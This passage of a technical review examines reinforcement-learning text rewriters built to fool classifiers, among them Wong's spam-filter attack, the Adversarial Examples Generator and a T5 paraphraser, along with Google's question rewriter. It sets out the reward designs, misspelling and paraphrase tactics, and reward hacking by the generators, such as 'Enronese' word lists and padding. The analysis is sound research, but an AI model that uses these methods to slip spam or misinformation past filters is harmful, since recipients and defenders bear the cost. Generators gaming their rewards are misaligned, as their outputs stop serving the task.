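Wong trained the generator on 1,717 spam messages that neither the filter nor the autoencoder had seen. In one of the better rewrites, from the run with a weight of 0.95, "Why pay more? get free life insurance quotes from the very best" became "why pay us? get your online insurance quotes from the very best". This is still clearly an insurance advertisement, so the correct label is still spam. The filter's probability for "ham" rose thirteenfold, but only from 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

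With equal weights, "now we have more fresh version of program" became "we have have your version of programs", and the probability rose from 0.00008 to 0.002. None of the rewrites Wong printed from this experiment turned a correct classification into a wrong one, which would have required a probability above 0.5. One rewrite scored 0.99, but the original spam message also scored 0.99 and so was already misclassified.

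In the samples, Wong saw the generator remove words strongly associated with spam, such as "medication" and "unsubscribe", or replace them with related but less suspicious ones. In an offer of "e-mail marketing with best services", it replaced "mail" and "best" with the placeholder for unknown words, which roughly doubled the probability, to about one in a million. But the placeholder is not a word, so no one could send this rewrite as a message.

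Wong judged the samples without outside raters, and some of the judgments are generous. A message promising to help the reader "look younger" and "lose weight" became "my age l i ve a long times weight weeks in in best". Wong lists this as an example of replacing words with semantically similar ones, but few readers would recognise the original offer. Every run collapsed within one to four epochs, so Wong could not evaluate the attack on a whole dataset, and the paper gives no success rate.

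It is also unclear how much of the rise in probability came from learning, because Wong did not compare the trained generator with random word changes or with the autoencoder before reinforcement learning. If a message is full of words with large positive weights, replacing some of them with almost anything will tend to lower the total weight.

*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) does compare its attack, a greedy search over synonym replacements, with random synonym replacement. On a different collection of spam and legitimate messages, the attack reduced the accuracy of a Naive Bayes filter from 97.1 to 15.1 percent, while random synonyms left it at 97.7 percent. The attack could replace up to half the words in a message, and it skipped the usual fluency check because much of the spam was already malformed. Even so, human raters who saw messages altered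 to fool a neural filter labeled 93 percent of them correctly, compared with 87 percent of the originals. An attack that used a Naive Bayes filter's scores could therefore fool it, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

### Drift, "Enronese" and collapse

Wong describes three ways training went wrong. In the first, the rewrites drifted from the original meaning, especially when the weight on fooling the filter was high. A message that began "winning notifications!!! easy way lottery agency number" became "winning winning!!! our teens health health promotions". A person might still call this spam, but it no longer advertises a lottery.

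The second failure was reward hacking. As training went on, the generator learned to string together words that the filter strongly associated with ham, as in "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz". Wong calls this language "Enronese". Since the filter ignores word order, a list of such words scores as well as a real business email.

The dataset made these words unusually effective. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, the 2006 paper by Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras that introduced it, took legitimate messages from the mailboxes of particular Enron employees and added spam from elsewhere. According to *Spam Mails Dataset* (2025), a catalogue entry for a version of the data, the legitimate messages came mainly from six employees, and the sources of spam included Project Honeypot, which collects mail sent to decoy addresses. One of Wong's sample messages begins "dear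 projecthoneypot". A filter trained on this data can do well by recognising Enron's internal vocabulary, even if it has learned little about spam in general.

The reward formula also favoured Enronese, even with equal weights. An exact copy of a typical spam message gets almost nothing for fooling the filter and the full 0.5 for similarity. A string of Enron words with a ham probability close to 1 gets about 0.5 for fooling the filter plus half its cosine similarity, so it outscores the copy whenever that similarity is noticeably above zero. With a weight of 0.95 on fooling the filter, the copy scores about 0.05 and the string about 0.95, even if the string's similarity is zero.

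Modest improvements earned very little reward by comparison. The rewrite about "your version of programs" gained about 0.001 from the filter. A fall in cosine similarity from 1 to 0.998 would have cancelled that gain, making the reward no higher than for copying the message.

The third failure was mode collapse, which ended every run. The generator produced repetitive tokens with little meaning, and adjusting the learning rate and other settings did not prevent it.

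### The 171 least certain messages

Wong suspected that the task was too hard, because most spam in the dataset has word counts nothing like those of ham, and the filter uses only word counts. In a second experiment, Wong trained only on the 10 percent of messages (171 of 1,717) that the filter was least confident were spam. Small edits to these messages could visibly affect the ham probability. For example, changing "I just found a site" to "i have found a site" raised it from 0.08 to 0.13.

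One rewrite did cross the threshold. The original was a typical advance-fee letter whose writer claimed to be the "son of the late former president" of some country. The generator, trained with a weight of 0.95, turned it into a text about having "contacted a director" that ended in "president - president president ceo". The probability rose from 0.008 to 0.984. This is a success by the filter's score, but the rewrite lost the story that made the letter a scam, and it is hard to say how a person would label it.

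Wong considered the word substitutions in this experiment more complex and meaningful than those in the first. The runs still collapsed after several epochs.

### Was GAN-style training to blame?

Wong attributes the collapse to the instability of GAN-style training and points out that Li and colleagues had the same trouble. Their training became unstable after a few hours even though the generator had started from a pretrained model. They explain that if the generator happens to get worse, the discriminator can recognise nearly all its replies as machine-written, so the generator gets low rewards for everything it writes. The low rewards indicate that its replies are bad, but the generator has almost no chance of finding a good one by random sampling.

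DANCin SEQ2SEQ used ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward function, despite its GAN terminology. In a GAN, the reward for a given text changes as the discriminator trains. Wong's filter and judge were both fixed, so the same rewrite of the same message always earned the same reward.

The loss of a useful reward signal, which Wong also mentions, could carry over. Judging by the numbers in the paper, the signal seems to have been extremely weak from the start. In the weight-loss example, the ham probability rose from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. On the filter's internal log-odds scale, this is 30 percent of the way to a misclassification, but it contributes only 0.0000000002 in the reward formula. A greedy word-level attack doesn't have this problem because it picks the highest-scoring candidate, however small the difference. A policy gradient multiplies each update by the size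 of the reward, so an improvement this small has practically no effect. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability would have produced a noticeable change in reward for such progress.

A weak signal can't be the whole explanation, because the generator also collapsed in the second experiment. The 171 messages in that experiment started with much higher probabilities, so improvements earned noticeable rewards.

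Another likely cause is that nothing kept the generator close to ordinary language. Li and colleagues stabilised their chatbot by training it on human replies between the reinforcement learning updates. Wong had no correct rewrites to train on, but could have mixed in ordinary paraphrases, or even further training on copying messages. The reward had no KL penalty either. Wong's starting model was also a poor source of alternatives. An autoencoder learns to give nearly all its probability to an exact copy, so anything else it samples is more likely to be a copying error than a paraphrase.

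These explanations are inferences from the design, since Wong did not test them separately. It would help to know how much reward the collapsed generator was earning. A high reward for its repetitive output would mean that training had maximised a bad reward, while a low one would mean that the updates had damaged the model before it could learn much. The second possibility is plausible because the runs were short, with only about 170 to 690 updates (one to four epochs of 1,717 messages in batches of 10).

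### Google's question rewriter

Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) built a system with nearly the same structure as Wong's, but for a helpful purpose. In *Ask the Right Questions*, they trained a seq2seq model to reword questions so that another program would answer them better, an approach they called *active question answering*. The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the program, BiDAF, picked its answers out of search results. Like the target of Wong's attack, BiDAF was a fixed black box. The reward was the F1 score, which measures how well the words of the program's answer match those of the correct one.

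Buck and colleagues, unlike Wong, began with a paraphrase model. They trained it to translate between six languages, using 11.4 million sentences from United Nations documents, and then had it "translate" from English to English. The results were poor at first. Given a question about the date of Super Bowl 50, the model produced "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" Further training on 1.5 million pairs of similar questions improved this to "What year did superbowl take place?"

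Buck and colleagues write that, although they started from a paraphrase model, training often collapsed, with the model producing the same meaningless question for every input. This earned a fair reward because BiDAF could often predict a likely answer from the search results alone. To counter this, they added an *entropy* bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible words. The bonus had to be small because a large one could make the output random. With it, they trained for 100,000 updates of 64 questions each.

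The collapses at Google happened without a changing discriminator or an autoencoder. This is evidence against GAN-style training being the main cause of Wong's trouble, and it suggests that a better starting model would not have been enough without some continuing constraint during training.

The table shows average results and what happened to one clue about Gandhi. The answer to that clue is the author of *War and Peace*. The clues in the dataset came with common words already removed. The last column gives the score when the system tried 20 rewrites and a separately trained network picked the best answer.

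| Version of the question | Gandhi example | Average length in words | F1, one version | F1, 20 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clue | "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace" | 9.6 | 34.6 | – |
| Paraphrase model | "Who influenced count wrote war?" | 6.3 | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" | 11.9 | 36.8 | 45.6 |

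The paraphrase model's question is the most natural of the three, but questions like it got worse answers than the original clues. Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single rewrite by 5.8 points but made the language stranger. Most of the final gain came from trying many versions, since the untrained paraphraser also reached 42.9 that way.

Buck and colleagues studied this language in the original paper and in a follow-up, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018). After reinforcement learning, 99.8 percent of the top rewrites began with "What is name", which never occurs in the original clues. They speculated that the model did this because nearly all the answers are names. The model also repeated informative words and reduced words to simpler forms, both old techniques in search engines. Sometimes it invented words, such as "densey" for "dense",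 which BiDAF could still use because it processes individual characters. On a standard test of paraphrasing, the model's score fell from 11.4 to 8.6.

Google's introduction to the system, *Open Sourcing Active Question Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Huebscher and Nogueira, 2018), instead gives a fluent example, in which "When was Tesla born?" becomes "Which year was Tesla born". Nothing in the reward favoured such English over "What is name gandhi gandhi". The entropy bonus could prevent collapse by encouraging variety. Unlike a KL penalty, however, it did not favour text to which the paraphrase model assigned high probability, so the questions could still become unnatural.

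A question rewriter can use strange language as long as the answers improve, but in an attack such language is a serious problem because it may change the text's correct label. The Google system started with millions of paraphrases and trained for much longer than Wong's, yet it still moved towards text that suited one particular program.

Later work shows how much the benefit depended on that program. *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita, 2018) combined ten rewriting models and raised BiDAF's score from 34.6 to 49.0. When BERT answered the questions instead, the score was 69.1 with or without the rewrites. Picking the best available answer every time would have given 75.4, so some rewrites helped BERT, but the system could not identify them. An attacker would not have this difficulty, because the victim's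 score immediately shows which rewrites have fooled it.

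## The Adversarial Examples Generator of Vijayaraghavan and Roy

In 2019, two years after Wong's spam experiment, Vijayaraghavan and Roy of the MIT Media Lab trained a rewriting model that was much better at fooling the models it attacked. Their *Adversarial Examples Generator* (AEG) cut the accuracy of a film review classifier from 89.95 to 18.5 percent. They do not mention any mode collapse. Like Google's question rewriter, the AEG started out as a paraphrase model. It also learned to misspell words, which makes it hard to tell how much of its success came from rewriting sentences.

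### Finding the words that matter

The attacker can see the victim's scores and has some labeled texts. Vijayaraghavan and Roy trained the victim on 60 percent of the texts in each dataset and the generator on a separate 30 percent.

The *encoder*, the half of the generator that reads the original, combines an embedding of each word with information about the letters in and around it. This helps with rare and misspelled words, which a purely word-based network would treat as the same unknown word.

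The encoder then computes a *summary vector*, a weighted average of its word representations. The weights are called *attention scores*, and training adjusts them so that the summary vector predicts the victim's output. Putting a lot of weight on "contrived" and "estranged" and little on "the" helps predict that the victim will classify the line about contrived situations as negative. The summary vector acts as a *substitute network*, a small imitation of the victim, and its attention scores suggest which words are worth changing.

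TextFooler gets similar information by deleting words one at a time, which it must repeat for every text, while the AEG learns during training to estimate how important each word is. The AEG's estimate may be wrong for a particular text because it comes from an imitation.

### A decoder that can misspell

The *decoder* writes the new text and has two levels. Both are gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The upper one chooses words. At each output position j, it also receives a *perturbation vector* v, which carries information about whether this is a good place for a change:

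v = f(sⱼ, cⱼ, S)

Here sⱼ is the current state of the word-level GRU, cⱼ summarises the parts of the original that are relevant at this position, S is the summary vector, and f is a learned function. The lower GRU works with letters and determines whether the word is misspelled. It is needed because no fixed vocabulary could list every possible misspelling.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy first trained this network on 5 million paraphrase pairs from existing collections, including Quora questions and Twitter posts. They inserted, deleted or replaced random letters in up to 10 percent of the words, and added some pairs that differed only in spelling. In their example, the input is "movie was good" and the target is "film is gud". The word-level GRU learns to produce "film", "is" and a placeholder for an unknown word, and the character-level GRU learns to spell out "gud".

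### An error in the printed loss

The second stage was self-critical training, with the greedy output's reward as the baseline. Vijayaraghavan and Roy print the loss, which training minimises, as

J = −Σⱼ (r(y′) − r(ŷ)) log p(ŷⱼ | ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁)

where y′ is the sample and ŷ the greedy output. In the method of Rennie and colleagues, the log-probability is that of the sample y′.

Suppose the greedy output gets a reward of 0.05 and the sample gets 0.6. The original method would make the sample more likely, but the printed loss would make the greedy output more likely because the sample's reward was higher. If the sample's reward were lower, the printed loss would make the greedy output less likely. The printed loss is probably a misprint, since training that favoured the worse text is unlikely to have produced such an effective attack.

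### Three rewards

The reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

r(y) = 1 · R_A + 0.5 · R_S + 0.25 · R_L

R_A is 1 minus the victim's probability for the correct label. R_S comes from a separate network trained to judge how well two texts match in meaning. R_L comes from another network, which approximates the *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. R_L is meant to keep changes small. Vijayaraghavan and Roy used a learned version so that nicknames and abbreviations would also count as similar to their full forms.

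The table applies these weights to invented scores between 0 and 1, where a higher R_L means more similar spelling. The victim model correctly labels the original review with 0.95 confidence.

| Output | R_A | R_S | R_L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Same sentence with a misspelling, fools the victim | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Faithful paraphrase with a new structure, fools the victim | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
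| Meaningless text, fools the victim | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.03 |

The misspelled sentence gets by far the highest reward. The paraphrase fools the victim just as well, but it loses most of the spelling reward because it uses different words in a different order, and it scores slightly below the meaningless text. The reward therefore favors misspellings wherever they are enough to fool the victim.

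Vijayaraghavan and Roy show the effect of each reward by reducing the other two to nearly zero. The original sentence is from a news story, in which "unions representing workers at turner newall say they are disappointed" after talks with the parent firm.

- With only the meaning reward, the sentence becomes "labor force at turner newall inform that they are upset with the meeting". This is a real paraphrase, if a clumsy one.
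- With only the spelling reward, the single change is "workrs" for "workers".
- With only the reward for fooling the victim, the unions become "unyons" and are "meeting at a new place with stricken parents and children".

The last version misstates what happened but is still recognisably English, which Vijayaraghavan and Roy attribute to the pretraining. They also write that very low values for some of the weights hurt the attack's performance and can change the meaning, but they give no figures.

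### What reinforcement learning added

Vijayaraghavan and Roy attacked two convolutional neural networks, which detect short patterns by sliding small filters along the text. One took words as input and classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. The other took characters as input and classified news items from the AG News dataset into four topics. Both designs were a few years old at the time and small by later standards.

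Vijayaraghavan and Roy report the relative fall in accuracy, so a fall of 79.43 percent from 89.95 percent leaves an accuracy of 18.5 percent. The table also gives the remaining accuracy, calculated from their figures.

| Attack | IMDB: relative fall | IMDB: accuracy left | AG News: relative fall | AG News: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word or letter changes | 2.46% | 87.7% | 9.64% | 80.5% |
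| Back-translation through German | 25.38% | 67.1% | 22.45% | 69.1% |
| AEG without reinforcement learning | 38.05% | 55.7% | 33.58% | 59.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 68.73% | 28.1% | 65.80% | 30.5% |
| Full AEG | 79.43% | 18.5% | 72.16% | 24.8% |

The version without reinforcement learning is the most informative comparison, and Wong's experiment had no equivalent. This version has the same design and the same 5 million training pairs, so its results show how much paraphrases and misspellings reduce the victim's accuracy when they aren't tailored to it. On IMDB, they removed more than a third of that accuracy. Training on the victim's scores roughly doubled the loss of accuracy on both datasets.

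The substitute network also learns from the victim, and Vijayaraghavan and Roy do not make clear whether the version without reinforcement learning includes it. If it does not, some of the difference between the versions may come from the substitute network. The comparison also counts every wrong answer, without checking whether the original text's correct label still applies to the rewrite. Reinforcement learning probably both found better ways to fool the victim and changed the correct label more often.

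The ablations, which removed one part of the design at a time, had much smaller effects. With a decoder that worked only with characters, the relative falls were 73.5 percent on IMDB and 68.64 percent on AG News. Without the perturbation vector, they were 71.45 and 65.91 percent. Each part added between 3 and 8 percentage points, compared with about 40 for reinforcement learning. Vijayaraghavan and Roy give one figure per variant, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

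### DeepWordBug as the standard to beat

DeepWordBug, the strongest competitor, only misspells words. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. One version ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with an "unknown" marker instead of deleting it. It then changes a letter or swaps two neighbouring letters in the most important words until it reaches a limit on the number of edits.

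Misspelling words works well against classifiers with a fixed vocabulary. A person reads "thuosands" as "thousands", but the classifier treats it as an unknown word, so the original word no longer contributes to the classification. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, changing "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands" in a refinancing advertisement lowered its spam score from 1.00 to 0.14.

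The AEG beat DeepWordBug by 10.7 percentage points on IMDB and 6.4 on AG News, but the second margin is doubtful. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's figure for DeepWordBug on AG News, 65.80 percent, is identical to one that Gao and colleagues had already published for a different character-based network, which had an accuracy of 90.0 percent instead of 89.11. Vijayaraghavan and Roy may have copied the figure instead of running the attack on their own network. Gao and colleagues did not test on IMDB, so the IMDB figure must come from elsewhere, presumably a new run.

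The result also depends on how many edits DeepWordBug may make. Gao and colleagues allowed 30, and their attack became more effective as the limit rose. Vijayaraghavan and Roy do not give the limit they used for their IMDB figure, and they do not limit how much the AEG may change. They also do not report query counts. The number of queries DeepWordBug needs grows in proportion to the length of each text, while the AEG makes its queries during training.

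Vijayaraghavan and Roy conclude that character-based classifiers are harder to fool because they cope better with misspellings. This is plausible, but the two classifiers they attacked also had different tasks and numbers of categories, so the experiment cannot show which difference made one harder to fool.

### Do the rewrites keep their labels?

To check whether the original labels still fit the rewrites, Vijayaraghavan and Roy took 100 random examples that the victim model had misclassified and showed each to three workers. The workers labeled the sentiment and rated the similarity to the original from 0 (very different) to 3 (very similar). Their labels matched the correct label of the original 94.6 percent of the time, and the average similarity rating was 1.916.

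These numbers suggest that most of the rewrites were real adversarial examples, even though they differed noticeably from the originals. Vijayaraghavan and Roy take the similarity score of 1.916 as evidence that the rewrites preserve meaning, but it is more than a third of the way down the scale from "very similar".

The label agreement may be too high, however, because the workers saw the original next to the rewrite. Someone who has just read a clearly positive review will probably label an ambiguous rewrite of it positive too. A better test would show the rewrite alone. The workers also rated only the full AEG's output, and only on the sentiment task, so their ratings don't show whether reinforcement learning made the rewrites less faithful or whether the rewritten news items kept their topics.

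The published examples give some reason to doubt that the rewrites preserve meaning. Vijayaraghavan and Roy print three film reviews that fooled the victim classifier. In one, "Generic and boring" became "mostly generic and borin", and the review is still plainly negative. In a mildly positive review, "the screenplay was OK" became "screenplay was mediocre", and "a tad too simplistic" became "too generic". In the third, a "charming, delightful, sad, funny" film became "charmng, delightfull, disappointing, sad, funny", and the added "disappointing" is some justification for a lower score.

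### Between rewriting and misspelling

The AEG generates a whole new text and can change the length and structure of the original, though the printed reviews rarely show such changes. For example, "the majority of action films are the same" became "most of the action movis are so similar", which goes beyond replacing single words with synonyms but keeps each phrase in place. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), who built a word-level attack in *Know Thine Enemy*, describe the AEG as a search for "the most successful word substitutions". That description fits much of the printed output, but the paraphrase about the labor force shows that the model can do more.

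Vijayaraghavan and Roy did not train an AEG without misspellings, which would have shown how much the paraphrasing contributes. Back-translation, which only paraphrases, reduced accuracy by about a quarter, but it had no feedback from the victim. Their results are therefore good evidence that a victim's scores can be used to train a generator, but much weaker evidence that new sentence structures, rather than misspellings, fool the victim.

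The distinction matters in practice because a defender can correct many misspellings before the text reaches the classifier. When Gao and colleagues put an autocorrector in front of a word-based news classifier, its accuracy under attack rose from 12.28 to 82.07 percent when the attack inserted one letter per word. When the attack deleted two letters per word, the corrector raised accuracy to only 33.67 percent. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) proposes a trained word recogniser for the same purpose. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) found in *BERT-Defense* that both this method and an ordinary spellchecker did poorly against harder changes, including misspellings based on sound. The AEG's "unyons" is a misspelling based on sound, but Vijayaraghavan and Roy did not test their attack against any such defence.

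Newer classifiers are also less sensitive to misspellings. Przybyła and colleagues ran DeepWordBug on four misinformation tasks. On average it fooled an LSTM classifier on 43 percent of the texts, BERT on 35 percent, and Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on 19 percent. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added realistic typing errors to the inputs of 18 open language models. Performance fell on every task, but much less on classifying how two sentences relate than on solving mathematical problems. These errors were random, though, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

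Misspellings can still fool recent models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports attacks on a classifier that predicts which of two long answers people will prefer, built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. DeepWordBug changed the classifier's prediction on 25 percent of the test cases, and TextFooler on 15.6 percent. But the classifier was right only about 65 percent of the time before the attacks, so many of its predictions may have been easy to change.

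## A T5 paraphraser trained with pass-or-fail constraints

Vijayaraghavan and Roy's reward added the scores together, so their generator could still score well after losing some meaning if the victim's confidence fell far enough. *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, a short 2022 workshop paper by Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, described a generator that earns nothing for a rewrite that fails any one of several checks. Roth and colleagues published the full version in 2024. Their trained model fooled a film review classifier on 85.5 percent of the test texts, up from 14.5 percent before reinforcement learning. But three of the researchers read a sample of successful rewrites of financial news and judged that only 59 percent still had the original's correct label.

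### From paraphrases to attacks

T5 is a family of pretrained models that take text as input and produce text as output. Roth and colleagues started from Parrot, a public version of T5 that writes paraphrases, so their model produced reasonable rewrites from the start of training, unlike Wong's autoencoder.

Roth and colleagues attacked two sentiment classifiers, both small, compressed models related to BERT. One labeled extracts from film reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. The other labeled sentences from financial news in the Financial PhraseBank as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers removed texts that the classifier misclassified and texts of more than 32 tokens, which left 2,972 training texts and 359 test texts for the film reviews, and 1,370 and 159 for the financial news.

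In each epoch, the generator samples one rewrite of every training text, and REINFORCE updates the model. The generator then writes 48 rewrites of each text. Scoring them takes 48 queries per text, and their mean reward becomes the baseline for that text in the next epoch.

Training stops when the success rate on a separate set of validation texts falls below its running median. In the 2022 version, Roth and colleagues used the test texts for this decision, which tends to inflate test results.

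### A reward with a cap

Let f(x)_y be the victim's confidence in the correct label y for the original x, and let x′ be the rewrite. The fall in confidence is V = f(x)_y − f(x′)_y, and the reward is

r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · V))

The gate δ is 1 if the rewrite passes every check and 0 otherwise. The cap of 10 takes effect once the confidence has fallen by 10/35, or about 0.29. The table gives invented results for a review with a baseline of 4, which the victim model labels correctly with 0.95 confidence.

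| Rewrite | Confidence in correct label | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the checks, small effect | 0.85 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Passes the checks, larger effect | 0.60 | 10 | +6 |
| Passes the checks, fools the victim | 0.35 | 10 | +6 |
| Fails a check, fools the victim | 0.02 | 0 | −4 |

The cap means the generator gets no extra reward for making a successful rewrite more extreme. However, the second rewrite gets the full reward even though a classifier with two labels would still predict the correct label at a confidence of 0.60. This does not seem to have made the attack less effective. Classifiers of this kind tend to be very confident, so a rewrite that lowers the confidence by 0.29 probably often lowers it much further.

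The last row shows how the gate discourages invalid text. A reward of zero counts against a rewrite only because the baseline is above zero. If all 48 rewrites of a review receive zero reward, the baseline is also zero, and the reward does not discourage nonsense for that review.

Starting from a good paraphraser makes it less likely that every rewrite fails. *TextCloak* (2026) instead uses graded penalties. Its generator rewrites texts so that language models learn less from them, and a rewrite that misses a threshold for meaning or naturalness loses reward in proportion to the shortfall, so a near miss scores better than gibberish. The drawback is that the weights on these penalties matter again, since a larger effect can earn the generator more reward than a small penalty removes.

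### A weak KL penalty

Roth and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty with a weight of 0.4, to keep the generator close to the original paraphraser. Both in this penalty and in the loss, they divide the log-probability of a rewrite by its length in tokens, T:

loss = −(r − b − 0.4 · D) · (1/T) log π(x′ | x), with D = (1/T) (log π(x′ | x) − log ρ(x′ | x))

Here π is the generator, ρ is the original paraphraser and b is the baseline. The log-probability of a text is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, so a longer text gets a lower total even if each token is just as likely. Dividing by T is meant to remove this disadvantage.

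It also makes the penalty small. Suppose the original paraphraser would add a certain stock phrase to a review once in a million times, and the trained generator adds it every time. The difference in log-probability is ln(10⁶), about 13.8. In a 20-token rewrite, that is 0.69 per token, which gives a penalty of 0.28, while the reward can be as high as 10. The penalty is therefore too small to keep the generator from adding the phrase to every review, though one of the checks may still reject it.

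### The five checks

A rewrite has to meet all of these conditions:

- **No contradiction.** An NLI model must give a probability below 0.2 that the rewrite contradicts the original. Roth and colleagues use this as a stand-in for label preservation.
- **Similar meaning.** The cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the two texts must be at least 0.8.
- **Acceptable English.** A language model trained to judge sentences must give a probability of at least 0.5 that the rewrite is linguistically acceptable.
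- **Similar length.** The two texts must be within 30 characters of each other.
- **No added contrast phrase.** The rewrite must not start or end with a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" unless the original does.

Roth and colleagues added the last two constraints after the generator learned to write very short sentences and to soften reviews with contrast phrases.

The contradiction check catches reversals of meaning that the similarity check can miss, because embeddings are poor at telling a statement from its opposite. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a popular embedding model to compare "Global warming is real" with several other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81 and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept the contradiction and reject the paraphrase.

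Roth and colleagues used a different embedding model, but the weakness is common. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, added or removed a negation in thousands of sentences and compared each result with its original. The similarities ranged from 0.6 to 1 for every model tested. Preventing reversed verdicts therefore depends almost entirely on the NLI model. Roth and colleagues used a very small one to save memory, and they acknowledge that larger models would do better.

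NLI models have trouble with negation too. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tested a model trained on three standard datasets. When a single negation affected the right answer, the model was correct 5 percent of the time. It was correct 91 percent of the time when two negations cancelled out, but a model can get those cases right by ignoring negation. The same negation appears in both sentences in these tests, so they don't measure whether a model notices that a rewrite has dropped a "not". The result still suggests that an NLI model can miss a reversal in meaning when the wording is unusual.

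The checks also do little to catch omissions. A rewrite that leaves out a criticism does not contradict the original, and its similarity can stay above 0.8 if the rest is unchanged. Kassem and Saad's reward is stricter because it requires the original and the rewrite to entail each other.

### Phone numbers and double negatives

Roth and colleagues catalogued what the generator produced during training. They illustrate it with a critic's verdict on the film *Safe Conduct*, which, "however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The table shows some of the entries. The paper does not report which check rejected which text, so the last column is inferred from what each check measures. The lengths are character counts.

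| Behaviour | Change to the review | Change in length | Check that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Ends after "well-intentioned" | −43 | Length |
| Very short sentence | Only the film's title is left | −82 | Length |
| Contradiction | "fails to hit" becomes "hit" | −9 | Contradiction |
| Double negative | "fails to fail to hit" | +8 | Contradiction |
| Padding | "and" six times at the end | +24 | Acceptability |
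| Phone numbers | The same number twice at the end | +26 | Acceptability, perhaps similarity |
| Contrast phrases | "although" at the start, "nonetheless" at the end | +22 | Contrast phrase |
| Rhetorical question | "but why?" at the end | +11 | None clearly |

The truncated review is 43 characters shorter than the original, so it fails the length limit. It also isn't a sentence and has lost the critic's main point, so the acceptability and similarity checks may reject it too, but the contradiction check is unlikely to. The length limit does not stop the padding or the phone numbers, which both add just under 30 characters. A generator could also drop a short clause from a longer review without reaching the limit.

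The double negative is the hardest case. "Fails to fail to hit" is grammatical and nearly matches the original in length and wording, so only the contradiction check can reject it. It also reverses the original's verdict, so if the check misses it, the victim model's "positive" is correct and the attack hasn't worked.

Other entries in the catalogue are ordinary paraphrasing, such as replacing "hit" with "strike" or moving the clause about ambition to the end. Roth and colleagues regard some of the rest, including ungrammatical text, as reward hacking. They argue that the reward can still work if this behaviour stays limited, since all the checks only approximate human judgment.

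### Success with 48 attempts

An attack succeeds if at least one of the 48 rewrites passes every check and changes the victim's label. The result depends heavily on *decoding*, the way the program picks 48 texts from the generator's probabilities. Sampling draws words at random. Beam search keeps the 48 most probable partial sentences at every step and returns the most probable complete ones. Diverse beam search divides the partial sentences into groups and penalises a group for choosing the same words as other groups. Roth and colleagues tried it with 6 groups (low diversity) and 48 (high diversity).

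They also trained the generator at two *temperatures*, 0.85 and 1.15. A higher temperature makes the rewrites sampled during training more varied but less likely to be valid English.

| Dataset | Decoding | Before training | Trained at 0.85 | Trained at 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | High-diversity beam search | 24.5% | 66.0% | 37.3% |
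| Rotten Tomatoes | Low-diversity beam search | 20.6% | 43.2% | 57.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sampling | 30.6% | 41.8% | 46.8% |
| Financial PhraseBank | Beam search | 11.3% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Financial PhraseBank | High-diversity beam search | 21.4% | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Financial PhraseBank | Low-diversity beam search | 13.2% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| Financial PhraseBank | Sampling | 20.8% | 72.3% | 83.6% |

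Beam search is the worst decoding method before reinforcement learning and the best after it. An ordinary paraphraser's most probable outputs are near-copies of the original, which rarely fool the victim model. Training raises the probability of rewrites that fool it, so beam search then finds them.

Training raised the success rate in every row, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Each figure for a trained model comes from the best of three runs with different random seeds. Roth and colleagues chose the run by its results on the validation texts, which is fairer than choosing by test results, but the figures still describe a good run rather than a typical one. They report substantial variation between seeds and some runs that failed to train properly. The gap between 66.0 and 37.3 percent for high-diversity beam search may be partly due to a lucky seed.

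The prose of the 2024 paper also gives different figures for beam search, 61.9 percent for Rotten Tomatoes and 82.0 percent for the Financial PhraseBank. A single run on the test texts could not produce either figure. With 359 film reviews, 222 successes would be 61.8 percent and 223 would be 62.1 percent, and no whole number of successes out of 159 gives 82.0 percent for the Financial PhraseBank. Averages over three runs could produce both figures. If they are averages, a typical run on the film reviews scores far below 85.5 percent, though still well above the original paraphraser.

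### "But there is something"

The successful rewrites of one negative review show that the generator had learned to add an unfinished "but" clause. The original complains of "unlikable characters" and a self-conscious "quirky hipness". All eight beam search rewrites that Roth and colleagues print keep most of this complaint. Seven end with "but there is something", and the eighth breaks off at "but there is some".

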